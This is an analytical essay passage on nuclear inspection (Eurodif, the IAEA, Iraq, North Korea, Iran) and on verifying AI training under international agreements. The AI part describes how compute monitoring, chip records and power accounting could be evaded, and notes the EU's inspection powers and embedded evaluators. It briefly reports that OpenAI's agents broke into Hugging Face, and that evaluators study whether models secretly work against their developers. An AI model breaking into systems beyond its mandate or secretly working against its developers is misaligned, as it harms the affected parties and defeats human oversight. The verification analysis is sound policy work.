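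Iran never received any of it, at first by its own choice. The revolutionary government of 1979 did not want nuclear power, so it cancelled the agreement and stopped paying in the year the plant opened. Iran then demanded its loan back, while France demanded compensation for the cancelled orders. In November 1986 Iran's official news agency said that France had repaid $330 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1986).

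By 1991 Iran had changed its mind about nuclear power. The Los Angeles Times' *Iranian Request for Uranium Brings Talks With France to a Halt* cites French newspapers as saying that the two foreign ministers were about to sign a settlement when the Iranian minister asked for enriched uranium. France replied that the contract had expired in 1990 and refused to deliver. Iran, by then under Western sanctions, settled at the end of the year for a total of $1.6 billion, covering the loan and interest, and kept its share in Sofidif. A French text reposted by Akhbarboom says that the 1991 terms gave Iran no access to the technology or right to take enriched uranium. Sofidif could attend Eurodif's supervisory board and collect dividends.

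Iranian officials blame American pressure on France and cite the episode as proof that their country must enrich its own uranium. Their argument is partly right. Iran itself broke the original contract, but when it wanted the uranium again, its share gave it no way to make France deliver.

The European shareholders, by contrast, had received completely secure supplies from Eurodif, in the IAEA group's view. Italy had taken 23 per cent of the output, could not use it all, and still had to pay for it. The partners also had to trust France's confidential technical assessment when Eurodif decided to replace diffusion with centrifuges. A shareholder's security seems to have depended much more on its relations with France than on the size of its share.

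Supplies that depend on good relations with the host do little to take away a country's innocent reason for building its own plant.

### Attempts to extend the model

In 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, asked governments to consider allowing weapon-usable material in civilian programmes only under multilateral control. The expert group he appointed the next year looked at three ways to do this: suppliers could guarantee fuel to countries that did not enrich, governments could turn national plants into multinational ones, or governments could build new joint plants.

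The experts thought Urenco was a good model for partners that already had the technology, and Eurodif a better one where most did not. Eurodif spread less knowledge, but that also meant it would appeal only to countries content to buy fuel and let someone else run the plant. They also suggested that safeguards should cover a joint plant's essential components and continue even if the host expelled its partners.

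The experts considered a binding rule that only multinational bodies could enrich uranium, which would have come close to the monopoly proposed in 1946. They doubted that governments would agree to one soon. The Non-Proliferation Treaty protects each member's right to peaceful nuclear technology, and states without nuclear weapons would probably give up part of that right only if the rule applied to everyone and the nuclear powers did more to disarm. The experts therefore recommended voluntary schemes. But many countries had little commercial reason to join one, because the market worked well. In two years, for example, one Finnish power plant had bought uranium from mines in seven countries and enrichment from three companies.

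Several proposals followed or were already under discussion. The Congressional Research Service's *Managing the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (2011) lists a Russian enrichment centre at Angarsk, a German plan for a multilateral enrichment "sanctuary" and an American fuel reserve. In 2015 the IAEA agreed with Kazakhstan to set up a fuel bank there, with $50 million from the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the investor Warren Buffett.

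The IAEA's uranium bank in Kazakhstan is a small example of international ownership. The agency owns up to 90 tonnes of uranium, which it can sell to a country whose normal supplies have failed. Kazakhstan would gain little by seizing the uranium, because it is only enriched enough for power reactors. But 90 tonnes is about enough to start up one large reactor, so the bank would do little to reassure a government that fears decades of refusals. Nephew and Clawson observe that it did not persuade Iran to turn off its centrifuges.

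### A consortium for Iran

On 31 May 2025, American negotiators reportedly offered Iran a regional enrichment consortium. Nephew and Clawson sorted the ideas for such a consortium into three types. The last column of the table below shows what each would leave within Iran's reach.

| Type | Iran's part | What Iran could seize |
|---|---|---|
| Financial stake | Iran pays for a share and receives fuel. | Only fuel already delivered |
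| Split work | Iran does one step, such as turning ore into gas, and others enrich. | A conversion plant and unenriched uranium |
| Black box | Iran hosts an enrichment plant that foreigners run. | Centrifuges and enriched uranium |

The first type repeats Eurodif, which Iran had already rejected as a model. The third repeats the seizure problem of 1946. Nephew and Clawson argued that negotiators should count every centrifuge in Iran as one that Iran might take, whoever first owned or operated it. They warned that Iran could also hold foreign staff hostage. They saw no shortage of fuel in the region, so it would be hard to justify spreading plants among several neighbours to create a strategic balance.

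War broke out in June 2025 before the two sides could agree. The idea returned in smaller forms the next year. In February 2026 Iranian officials suggested a regional group to make fuel plates from enriched uranium, according to Tiền Phong's *Iran có thể gửi một phần uranium làm giàu đến Nga*. American and Israeli strikes followed that month. In April a deputy speaker of Iran's parliament said that the United States and Saudi Arabia were to join a consortium inside Iran to dilute 450 kilograms of enriched uranium, but that Washington had backed out (Iran International, *Iran accepted uranium dilution, but US backed out, MP says*, 2026).

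By June the talks centred on enrichment limits, the stockpile, the dismantling of sites and snap inspections, according to Ynet's *US-Iran talks narrowed to four nuclear issues before attacks* (2026). A ceasefire that month soon collapsed. The United States has since demanded written guarantees that Iran will not enrich again, and Iran refuses to send its stockpile abroad, according to the Hindustan Times' *US-Iran nuclear talks hit deadlock over enriched uranium stockpile, military escalation feared*. Mediators have made new proposals, but officials have not disclosed the details, according to Israel National News' *Iran may resume nuclear negotiations*. The parties have not agreed on a consortium, and the public argument is mostly about whether Iran may enrich at all.

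### Fewer plants and closer observation

Shared ownership probably prevented a few national enrichment plants. Belgium, Italy and Spain bought into Eurodif and never built commercial plants of their own, though the cost might have deterred them anyway. Urenco's effect on the number of plants is harder to see, because each founding country ended up with one on its own territory.

Urenco gave its partners a closer view of each other's work. Colleagues who design, supply and manage plants together can notice things that a visiting inspector might miss, and the IAEA group expected this to discourage diversion and seizure. No Urenco partner is known to have tried either. But the partners were allies and inspectors also checked the plants, so it is hard to say how much shared ownership contributed.

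Joint ownership did very little to control enrichment in other countries. In 2005 the experts listed enrichment plants in nine countries besides France and the three Urenco founders: Argentina, Brazil, China, India, Iran, Japan, Pakistan, Russia and the United States. They also wrote that the centrifuges needed to make enough uranium for one bomb would fit in a good-sized conference room. An international monopoly could have made such a plant illegal, but someone would still have had to find it.

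## The record of inspection under the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The IAEA became responsible for finding hidden plants. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since March 1970, recognises five nuclear powers: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. All other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and let IAEA inspectors check all their nuclear material, but they can still own that material, enrich uranium and run reactors. Barnard and colleagues expected an arrangement much like this to fail, and more than fifty years of inspection should show how accurate they were.

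The consultants had in mind a world in which the great powers gave up the bomb and relied on inspectors to verify one another's compliance, but the treaty has never tested inspection under those conditions. The five nuclear powers kept their weapons and accept IAEA checks only voluntarily and at selected facilities, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. The treaty has therefore tested inspection mostly on weaker countries, many of which had a nuclear-armed ally to protect them.

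### How inspectors check a plant

A country first declares its plants and the nuclear material in them. Inspectors then compare what should be there with what is there. If a store begins the year with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 50 and ships 30, it should end with 120. If the inspectors can find only 118, they have to explain the missing 2 kilograms.

Measurements of nuclear material are never exact, and the errors matter most in plants that handle large amounts of powder or liquid. A large reprocessing plant can separate 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year, so a 1 per cent error would be 80 kilograms, enough for several bombs. An international owner would have the same difficulty, because it would weigh the same material with the same instruments.

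Inspectors therefore also use seals and cameras. A seal shows whether anyone has opened a container, though it does not prevent them from doing so. If the seal is intact, inspectors do not have to measure the contents again at every visit. In 2025 the IAEA verified more than 24,000 seals and maintained nearly 1,400 cameras, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

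The IAEA plans inspections around a "significant quantity", the approximate amount of nuclear material from which someone might be able to make a bomb. This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in uranium enriched to at least 20 per cent. *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, warns against confusing this amount with the critical mass, because it allows for material lost in processing. The threshold is still not very cautious, since the Nagasaki bomb contained only about 6 kilograms of plutonium.

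The IAEA also aims to detect the loss of a significant quantity within a month if the material is separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium, within three months if the plutonium is still in used fuel, and within a year if the uranium would need further enrichment. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* examines the principle behind these deadlines, which is that detection should take about as long as turning the material into bomb parts. The calculation assumes that the state has already made and tested everything else. But the IAEA estimates that a well-prepared state could turn plutonium metal into bomb parts in 7 to 10 days, so a monthly check might come too late.

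### Iraq's undeclared enrichment

Iraq joined the treaty in 1969. Inspectors regularly checked the fuel of its research reactors at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, and found nothing missing. During the 1980s Iraq was also trying to enrich uranium in buildings it had not declared, some of them at Tuwaitha. Routine inspections covered only agreed points in the declared facilities.

Iraq's main method used large electromagnets to separate uranium-235 from uranium-238. The Americans had done this at Oak Ridge during the Second World War and then abandoned it as wasteful. The method was so old that Western experts had more or less stopped looking for it. Barnard and colleagues had worried instead that inspectors would miss a process they had never heard of.

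The programme came to light only after Iraq lost the Gulf War. In April 1991 a Security Council resolution gave inspectors much wider access, and in June a team photographed trucks driving away with the magnets while Iraqi guards fired warning shots. Iraq admitted to the programme in July. It had made only small amounts of slightly enriched uranium, far too little for a bomb.

After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq's government also ordered its scientists to divert the highly enriched reactor fuel that inspectors were checking and make a bomb from it within months. The inspectors had been visiting about every six months, so the scientists could have done much of the work between visits. The war stopped the work. Inspectors learned the details in 1995, when Hussein Kamel, who had run Iraq's weapons programmes, fled to Jordan.

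An Atomic Development Authority might have done better at Tuwaitha, because its own staff would have worked there every day and might have noticed something odd in the neighbouring buildings. It would have had no staff at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad, where Iraq was building its main production plant, so it would have had to search for a clandestine facility, as the IAEA did.

### North Korea's false declaration

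North Korea joined the treaty in 1985 but did not let the IAEA start inspections until 1992. It declared that it had separated plutonium only once, in 1990, and had produced about 90 grams. Inspectors wiped surfaces at its Yongbyon site with cloth and sent the dust to laboratories, a technique called environmental sampling that can identify single particles. Plutonium's composition changes as it ages, so laboratories can estimate when it was separated. The samples showed that North Korea had separated plutonium at least three times, in different years.

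The United States also supplied satellite pictures of what looked like two hidden waste stores. When the IAEA asked to inspect them in February 1993, North Korea refused, and the next month it announced that it was leaving the treaty. The inspectors had done about as well as could be expected, exposing a false declaration within about a year of arriving even though North Korea controlled everything they saw at the site.

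Inspection did not stop North Korea from building a nuclear weapon. Under the 1994 agreement that also created the Korean Peninsula Energy Development Organization (KEDO), North Korea froze its reactor, and inspectors stayed to watch about 8,000 used fuel rods. The government expelled them in December 2002. By its own account, it then extracted the plutonium from the rods, and it tested its first weapon in October 2006. The episode resembles open seizure much more than secret diversion, because inspectors knew where the fuel was until they were expelled. The government could have expelled an international owner too.

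Inspectors returned to Yongbyon in 2007 and had to leave again in April 2009. In November 2010 North Korea showed the American physicist Siegfried Hecker a hall there that it said held 2,000 centrifuges. Outside experts had studied satellite images of the site for years without publicly identifying the plant. An ninh Thủ đô's *Tổng giám đốc IAEA nói gì về hoạt động làm giàu urani* reports that Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, told its board on 18 November 2026 that work to extend an enrichment plant at Yongbyon had been under way since mid-September and that the outside of the extension was complete by late October. Satellite images of the outside cannot show how many centrifuges North Korea will install in the extension.

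### Wider access from 1997

Governments concluded from the cases of Iraq and North Korea that checking declared material was not enough. In May 1997 the IAEA's board approved a model Additional Protocol, a voluntary supplement to a country's safeguards agreement. A country that accepts it must describe its whole nuclear industry, from uranium mines to workshops that make centrifuge parts. It must also let inspectors visit more places, usually at 24 hours' notice, and take environmental samples there.

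In 2024 the protocol was in force in 137 countries with full safeguards agreements, according to a table published by JAEA, Japan's atomic energy agency. The IAEA found no sign of undeclared nuclear activity in 75 of them. It was still evaluating 61 others, which does not mean it suspected them. Where a country has not accepted the protocol, the IAEA's conclusion covers only declared material, so it gives little assurance against a hidden program like Iraq's.

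### Iran before the strikes

In August 2002 an Iranian exile group revealed that Iran was building an enrichment plant at Natanz. Building it in secret was not clearly a violation. Under the rule that then applied to Iran, a country normally had to give the IAEA a new plant's design only 180 days before nuclear material was due to arrive. Under an international monopoly, the construction itself would have been illegal. Natanz therefore strongly supports the consultants' bright line, though a simple ban on national enrichment would have worked just as well.

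Iran had broken other rules. In 2003 inspectors found enriched uranium in samples from a workshop in Tehran where Iran had secretly tested centrifuges, even though Iran had renovated the building before letting them in to take samples.

In July 2015 Iran agreed with six other governments to enrich uranium to at most 3.67 per cent and to keep at most 300 kilograms of it. Inspectors could also monitor uranium mills and the manufacture of centrifuges, so the deal came close to the control of every stage that the consultants had thought necessary. The IAEA (2025) put the cost of verifying the deal and applying the Additional Protocol in Iran at €10.4 million a year. Although the agency repeatedly found Iran within the main limits, the United States left the deal in May 2018, and Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019.

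Iran stopped applying the protocol in February 2021 and began enriching to 60 per cent two months later. In June 2022 it removed the cameras and other equipment that the IAEA had installed under the deal. The IAEA (2025) has since written that it will never be able to reconstruct what happened to Iran's centrifuges and their parts during the gap in monitoring.

Meanwhile, sampling was turning up evidence of much older work. Grossi told the IAEA board that inspectors had found man-made uranium particles at three undeclared places they visited in 2019 and 2020. On 31 May 2025 the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) linked two of these places, and one other, to an undeclared nuclear programme that Iran had run until the early 2000s. The finding came some twenty years after the programme ended, far too late to serve as a warning.

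The inspectors were much quicker with the declared stockpile. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026) estimates that on 13 June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60 per cent, of which inspectors had verified 432.9 kilograms. At 60 per cent, the stockpile would contain about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. By the standard formula for separation effort, enriching uranium to 60 per cent takes about 97 per cent of the work needed to reach 90 per cent. No other treaty member without nuclear weapons has accumulated such material, and Iran produced most of it in plants that inspectors were visiting.

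### Iran since June 2025

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found that Iran was not complying with its safeguards agreement. The same day, Iran declared a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Inspectors were due to visit it on 13 June, according to Libnanews' *Iran* (2026), but Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites that morning. The United States bombed three of them on 22 June, and by the end of the month the IAEA had withdrawn its inspectors for their safety.

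In July 2025 Iran passed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA. The agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, and the Iranian foreign minister agreed in September on how to resume inspections, but Iran ended that agreement in November. In February 2026 the IAEA told Iran that satellite images showed regular traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels, where Iran had stored some of its uranium enriched to 20 and 60 per cent. The IAEA could not send inspectors to check. American and Israeli forces attacked Iran again on 28 February.

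Since then, inspectors have visited only the Bushehr nuclear power plant. They went on 1–3 June and, according to JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn't disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026), again on 12–15 September. Bomb damage does not fully explain the lack of visits elsewhere, because the IAEA listed 13 declared facilities that the June 2025 strikes had not affected, and ten of these are not at Bushehr. The IAEA still does not know exactly where the fourth enrichment plant is, according to the UK Government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), a joint statement with France, Germany and the United States.

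Iran and the Western governments blame each other for the halt in inspections at the bombed sites. On 19 November 2026 the four Western governments accused Iran of "stonewalling" and said that no technical obstacle kept inspectors out (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, 2026). Ten days later Mohammad Eslami, Iran's nuclear chief, said that the IAEA could not demand inspections under threat of attack while refusing to condemn the strikes (The Times of Israel, *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes*, 2026). But Grossi had told the board on the first day of the war that nobody should ever attack nuclear facilities. Eslami also said that Iran had put sites underground because it feared attack. If so, burying a plant is weaker evidence of a bomb programme.

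Nobody outside Iran can now verify where the uranium enriched to 60 per cent is. Libnanews points out that this does not prove Iran has diverted it. Inspection gave other governments years of warning about a growing stockpile, but it could not make them agree on a response or guarantee inspectors' access once some of them chose war. International ownership might have prevented the stockpile if Iran had let an international monopoly do all the enriching. But Iran, whose share in Eurodif had brought it no uranium, was unlikely to accept that.

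### Three hundred inspectors for one plant

The consultants had cited an estimate that a single diffusion plant would need 300 inspectors. The IAEA has a few hundred for the whole world. According to Yeni Şafak's *IAEA urges Iran to grant nuclear inspectors immediate access*, IAEA inspectors spent more than 14,000 days in the field at over 1,400 facilities in 2025, or about ten days per facility. At 220 working days a year, 300 inspectors would spend 66,000 days at one plant, nearly five times the IAEA's worldwide total.

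Funding for inspection is also modest. *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* gives the IAEA a regular budget of €442.1 million for 2026, which pays for work on medicine, farming and reactor safety as well as safeguards. Even if all of it went to safeguards, it would come to about €316,000 per facility.

This comparison is not quite fair, because many of the 1,400 facilities are small or simple and inspectors now rely on cameras for much of the monitoring. The consultants' estimate was also for preventing diversion, whereas the IAEA tries only to detect it in time. A centrifuge plant is a closer comparison. In 1983 the countries with centrifuge technology agreed that inspectors could make unannounced visits to the centrifuge halls, typically 4 to 12 times a year, alongside their routine checks, which takes only a small team. Nearly all the large diffusion plants were in nuclear-armed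 countries, so nobody really tested the figure of 300 on the kind of plant it described.

With more inspectors, the IAEA might have visited Iraq more often and caught its planned diversion sooner, but a larger staff would make no difference at Isfahan, where Iran refuses to admit IAEA inspectors.

### Scoring the prediction

The table scores the premises of 1946 against this record.

| Premise | Score | Main evidence |
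|---|---|---|
| Peaceful and military work share most steps. | Borne out | Iran did nearly all the enrichment needed for a bomb in declared plants. |
| Every stage needs control. | Borne out | Checks on declared material missed Iraq's programme. |
| Inspectors fall behind new science. | Mostly refuted | Iraq's main method was old, and sampling exposed work that North Korea and Iran had tried to conceal. |
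| Policing attracts poor recruits. | Refuted | Inspectors exposed North Korea's false declaration within about a year. |
| One plant needs 300 inspectors. | Refuted for centrifuge plants, untested for large diffusion plants | Small teams visit centrifuge plants. |
| Foreign staff cause friction. | Refuted in most countries | Inspectors work routinely in well over a hundred countries. |
| Inspection challenges national good faith. | Borne out in a few countries | Iraq, North Korea and Iran all obstructed inspectors who asked about undeclared work. |
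| Suspicion leads governments to cheat. | Untested among great powers | None of them gave up its weapons and relied on inspection. |

The consultants were right about the technology but too pessimistic about the inspectors. They were also partly wrong to think that a secret programme from mine to bomb would be too large to hide, since Iraq hid much of one for about a decade.

The premise about suspicion matters most, because the argument against inspection rested on rivalry. Argentina and Brazil had each built an enrichment plant outside international safeguards, partly out of suspicion of the other. In 1991 they set up a joint agency in which Brazilian inspectors check Argentine plants and Argentine inspectors check Brazilian ones, and neither country has built a bomb. But civilian governments had replaced military governments in both countries, and relations had improved, before the inspections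 began. Their experience shows that inspection can help rivals who want to stop competing, but it is much weaker evidence of how the United States and the Soviet Union would have behaved in 1946.

### What nine nuclear-armed states can show

The Parliament Magazine's *Inside the IAEA, where the world's nuclear order is secured* lists nine countries that now have nuclear weapons: the five that the treaty recognises, plus India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. People sometimes cite this number as proof that inspection worked, because President Kennedy feared in 1963 that there might be 15 to 25 nuclear powers in the 1970s. Others cite it as proof that inspection failed, because only five countries had nuclear weapons when the treaty opened for signature in 1968, or six if Israel already had a bomb.

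The number of countries with nuclear weapons is weak evidence for or against inspection. The five recognised powers had all tested weapons before the treaty existed. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined it, so IAEA inspectors have checked only particular plants and materials there. North Korea is the only country to have built a bomb after accepting inspection of all its nuclear material. But inspection alone does not explain why other countries have held back, since American protection, the cost of a bomb programme and a lack of interest also kept countries from building weapons.

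The number of nuclear-armed states is even weaker evidence of how well international ownership would have worked. The Atomic Development Authority would have started work in the late 1940s, when only the United States had a bomb, and with Soviet cooperation it might have kept that number very low. But if the arrangement had collapsed, every country that hosted its plants would have had a head start towards a bomb.

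## Inspecting AI laboratories and data centres that go on training

Inspection alone could work for AI much as it does under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Companies and governments would build frontier models in their own data centres under agreed rules. One rule might require developers to test each new model for its ability to help someone make a biological weapon, and to deal with any serious risk before releasing it. Much of the equipment for checking compliance does not exist yet. But in 2026 the European Union gained legal powers to examine AI models, and two leading American developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, began to let outside evaluators into their companies.

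### Four things to check

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), adapts a framework that the IAEA uses. The scheme covers only large-scale computing, defined as thousands of high-end chips running for several months. It starts with declarations, as nuclear inspection does. Owners report their clusters (sets of chips under one owner's control) and what they used them for. They also submit the weights, data and code for checking, through technology meant to keep these secret.

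Inspectors would count computing because the alternatives are harder to trace. Electricity has too many other uses, and algorithms take up almost no space.

The table lists the four checks in the scheme, with an example of each violation and its nearest nuclear equivalent.

| Check | Possible violation | Nuclear equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| The owner used declared computing as declared. | A company reports false training data for a model. | A false entry in a plant's accounts |
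| The declared models, data and code have the required properties. | A company releases a model that fails a required safety test. | Enriching uranium above the permitted level |
| The declared clusters did nothing else. | A company trains a second model on a declared cluster and does not report it. | Diversion |
| Nobody has an undeclared cluster. | A government trains models in a hidden data centre. | A clandestine facility |

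A government that wants to cheat has to evade only one of these checks, and will probably choose the weakest. If inspectors would catch 95 per cent of false declarations but only 30 per cent of hidden data centres, the government would build a hidden data centre, and better tests at the declared ones would not help to stop it.

Baker and colleagues therefore want several independent ways of making each check. They describe six, which they call layers. If three independent methods each caught half of all violations, a violation would have a one in eight chance of escaping all three. The benefit is smaller if the methods tend to miss the same violations.

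### Records kept by the chips

The most direct method uses security features built into the AI chips. One of these, secure boot, lets a chip start only with approved system software, which could make the chip keep a signed record of the code and data used to produce each model. Inspectors would learn more this way than with any other method, because they would not have to infer from the outside what a chip was doing.

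A related feature, Confidential Computing, could let inspectors test a model without seeing its weights or showing the company their questions. The British government's AI Security Institute has used it in a pilot with Anthropic.

Anyone who broke the chip's security could forge the records or stop the chip from making them. This is a serious worry because such security features have often failed. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high security rating. Intel reported that 55 vulnerabilities were found in 2024 in features of this kind made by Intel and its competitor AMD. China and the United States might also each distrust chips designed in the other country.

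This method would need much more secure chips than those in use when Baker and colleagues wrote in July 2025. Owners usually cannot repair a flaw in the hardware itself, and replacing 4 million Nvidia H100 chips, roughly as many data-centre chips as Nvidia shipped in 2023, would cost about $120 billion. Researchers also needed a reliable way for the system software to recognise code, weights and data that an owner had disguised.

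### Devices attached from outside

Inspectors could instead attach their own devices to existing chips. A network tap would record a random sample of the data passing between chips, and inspectors would compare it with what the declared job should have sent. A cheat might try to disguise a forbidden job's traffic as that of a permitted one. As of 2025, nobody had shown how to rule this out from the recorded data, and the strongest version of this approach would need redesigned hardware around the chips.

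The owner would also fear that a tap was a spying device. Baker and colleagues suggest that both sides agree on a simple, open design and take apart random samples of the devices. This would be slow, but arms inspectors have faced similar suspicions for decades.

Inspectors can also measure the chips' power use, temperature and electromagnetic signals. If a cluster uses more power or time than its declared jobs need, it may be doing something else. This method closely resembles nuclear accounting and has the same weakness, which is that a small percentage error in a large total can hide a significant amount. A cluster of 100,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, can do about 3.1 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days. An error of 2 per cent would be 6.2 × 10²⁴ operations, enough to train a model with 100 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens.

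Such a model would be well behind the frontier, and an owner who secretly used half the cluster would be much easier to catch. Measuring power is therefore a reasonable way to look for large hidden training runs, but a poor one for small runs.

Power readings cannot show whether the owner has described a job truthfully. To check this, inspectors could rerun random parts of the job on chips they trust. Suppose a developer divides a training run into 1,000 segments and falsifies 50. Inspectors who rerun 60 segments chosen at random have about a 96 per cent chance of including at least one false segment. Rerunning 60 segments would take a cluster of 1,000 chips about ten days for the model just described.

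The calculation assumes that a false segment will fail when inspectors repeat it. A developer who had not done the original work might still construct data or code that passes the test, so inspectors would need further tests to detect this. Inspectors also cannot detect an undeclared run by repeating a declared one.

The repeated work would need to run on a cluster that neither side could abuse. Baker and colleagues propose that inspectors supply and guard the chips, while the developer controls everything that leaves the room. The developer might release only a "pass" or "fail", making it very hard to smuggle out the weights. In 2025 such clusters, suitable sensors and tamper-proof enclosures still had to be built.

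### Looking for hidden clusters

None of these devices would help at a data centre that inspectors did not know about. Inspectors could try to prevent hidden clusters by tracking chips from the factory until their owners destroyed them, and by checking a random sample along the way. They would also have to find large clusters built before the tracking began.

A more drastic idea is to make chips that slow down unless they regularly receive a new licence. Without new licences, a hidden cluster would soon become useless. But whoever issued the licences could also shut down a country's lawful AI industry, so Baker and colleagues discuss requiring several parties to approve any such action. A government that cared about sovereignty as much as Gromyko did in 1946 would probably want a veto.

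### Information from people

The other three methods are whistleblowing, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They need little new technology, so governments could start using them soonest. They could also reveal any of the four kinds of violation. For example, an engineer who helped build a hidden data centre may know both where it is and what it does.

The nuclear record gives some reason for confidence in human sources, since exiles revealed the plant at Natanz and a defector supplied the details of Iraq's planned diversion.

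A government could defeat both whistleblowing and interviews by choosing a small, loyal team, threatening its members' families, and training them to lie. Because the same steps could defeat both methods, using them together gives less assurance than using two independent methods would. Another country's intelligence agencies might still intercept the team's messages, but that country may not want to share its evidence, and others may not believe it. An international whistleblowing scheme would also need a way to protect people from their own state.

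Baker and colleagues concluded that states could eventually check compliance with some confidence, but that a determined cheat could probably get round the technical methods until engineers made substantial progress. That seems right, so a regime starting soon would depend heavily on people.

### The European Commission's powers

The European Commission has the strongest legal powers of inspection in 2026. Its AI Office began enforcing the EU's AI Act against developers of general-purpose models on 2 August. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), the office can request technical documents, evaluate models, demand corrections and issue fines. Developers of the most advanced models must deal with risks including cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control.

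The office sent its first formal questions in late August. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Some of the questions concerned security, outside evaluation, and how developers monitor models after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. If the answers are inadequate, the office can evaluate a model itself.

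On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told journalists that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The Commission was also working on secure environments for testing models, so that it would not have to rely on what developers told it, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* reports that the Commission has a panel of 60 independent experts and a confidential whistleblower tool.

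Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that by late November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about safety incidents. It asked how many there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

The same newsletter describes an open letter to EU leaders from three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers. The signatories complained that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations, and asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing and test results. The Commission therefore has the right to ask companies about their computing but few means of checking their answers.

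Its most severe sanction, withdrawing a model from the European market, is also limited. Withdrawal would cost a company money, but the company could still use the model internally or sell it elsewhere.

### Tests before release and the White House accord

Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test some models before release under voluntary agreements with developers. In June 2026 President Trump ordered officials to set up a voluntary system for the government to examine frontier models before release, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

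Pre-release tests mainly cover the properties of a declared model. They do not show how the developer has used the rest of its chips, and they may come too late if a model does damage during development. Such damage became a practical concern in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face.

On 29 September Trump and executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised to monitor its models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and put an independent board committee in charge of oversight. The accord is voluntary, and Kumari notes in *US AI accord* that it sets no single testing method and creates no common government-appointed auditor.

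Five days later Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", led by the director of national intelligence, to coordinate federal policy (Carter 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The force has 120 days, until the start of February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already gone further in an essay on 12 September, promising to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman of OpenAI soon made a similar pledge. Embedded evaluators can watch a model develop during training and talk to the people making it, whereas earlier outside testers mostly saw a model when it was nearly finished.

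Anthropic and OpenAI were more cautious in negotiations. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports, citing two people familiar with the talks, that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators published. Three days later, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had reportedly progressed. Anthropic said this account did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not asking to approve the full text of reports.

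On 15 October Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give such access to METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. Six METR employees have Anthropic computers, office space and access to internal systems, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may criticise publicly without revealing the redacted text.

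Other evaluators have less freedom. At Anthropic's lowest tier of access, evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need the company's approval before they publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, started at this tier by reviewing one chapter of a risk report.

OpenAI named its own evaluators on 16 November. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, they have the following tasks:

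- Apollo Research examines whether selected models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- Goodfire analyses models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.
- METR assesses alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training in which a model learns from how well it does at tasks).
- Transluce looks for gaps in OpenAI's own tests of its models' alignment.

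OpenAI offers access to some of its source code, training data and unfinished models, depending on the task. Critics replied that this was much less than an employee would see. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four groups seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI said that evaluators could ask to speak to other employees and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

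The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), welcomed the programme and the choice of evaluators but thought the programme did not meet Altman's pledge. I think he is right about the pledge. An evaluator who can talk only to approved people is poorly placed to learn what the company has not thought of or would prefer not to discuss.

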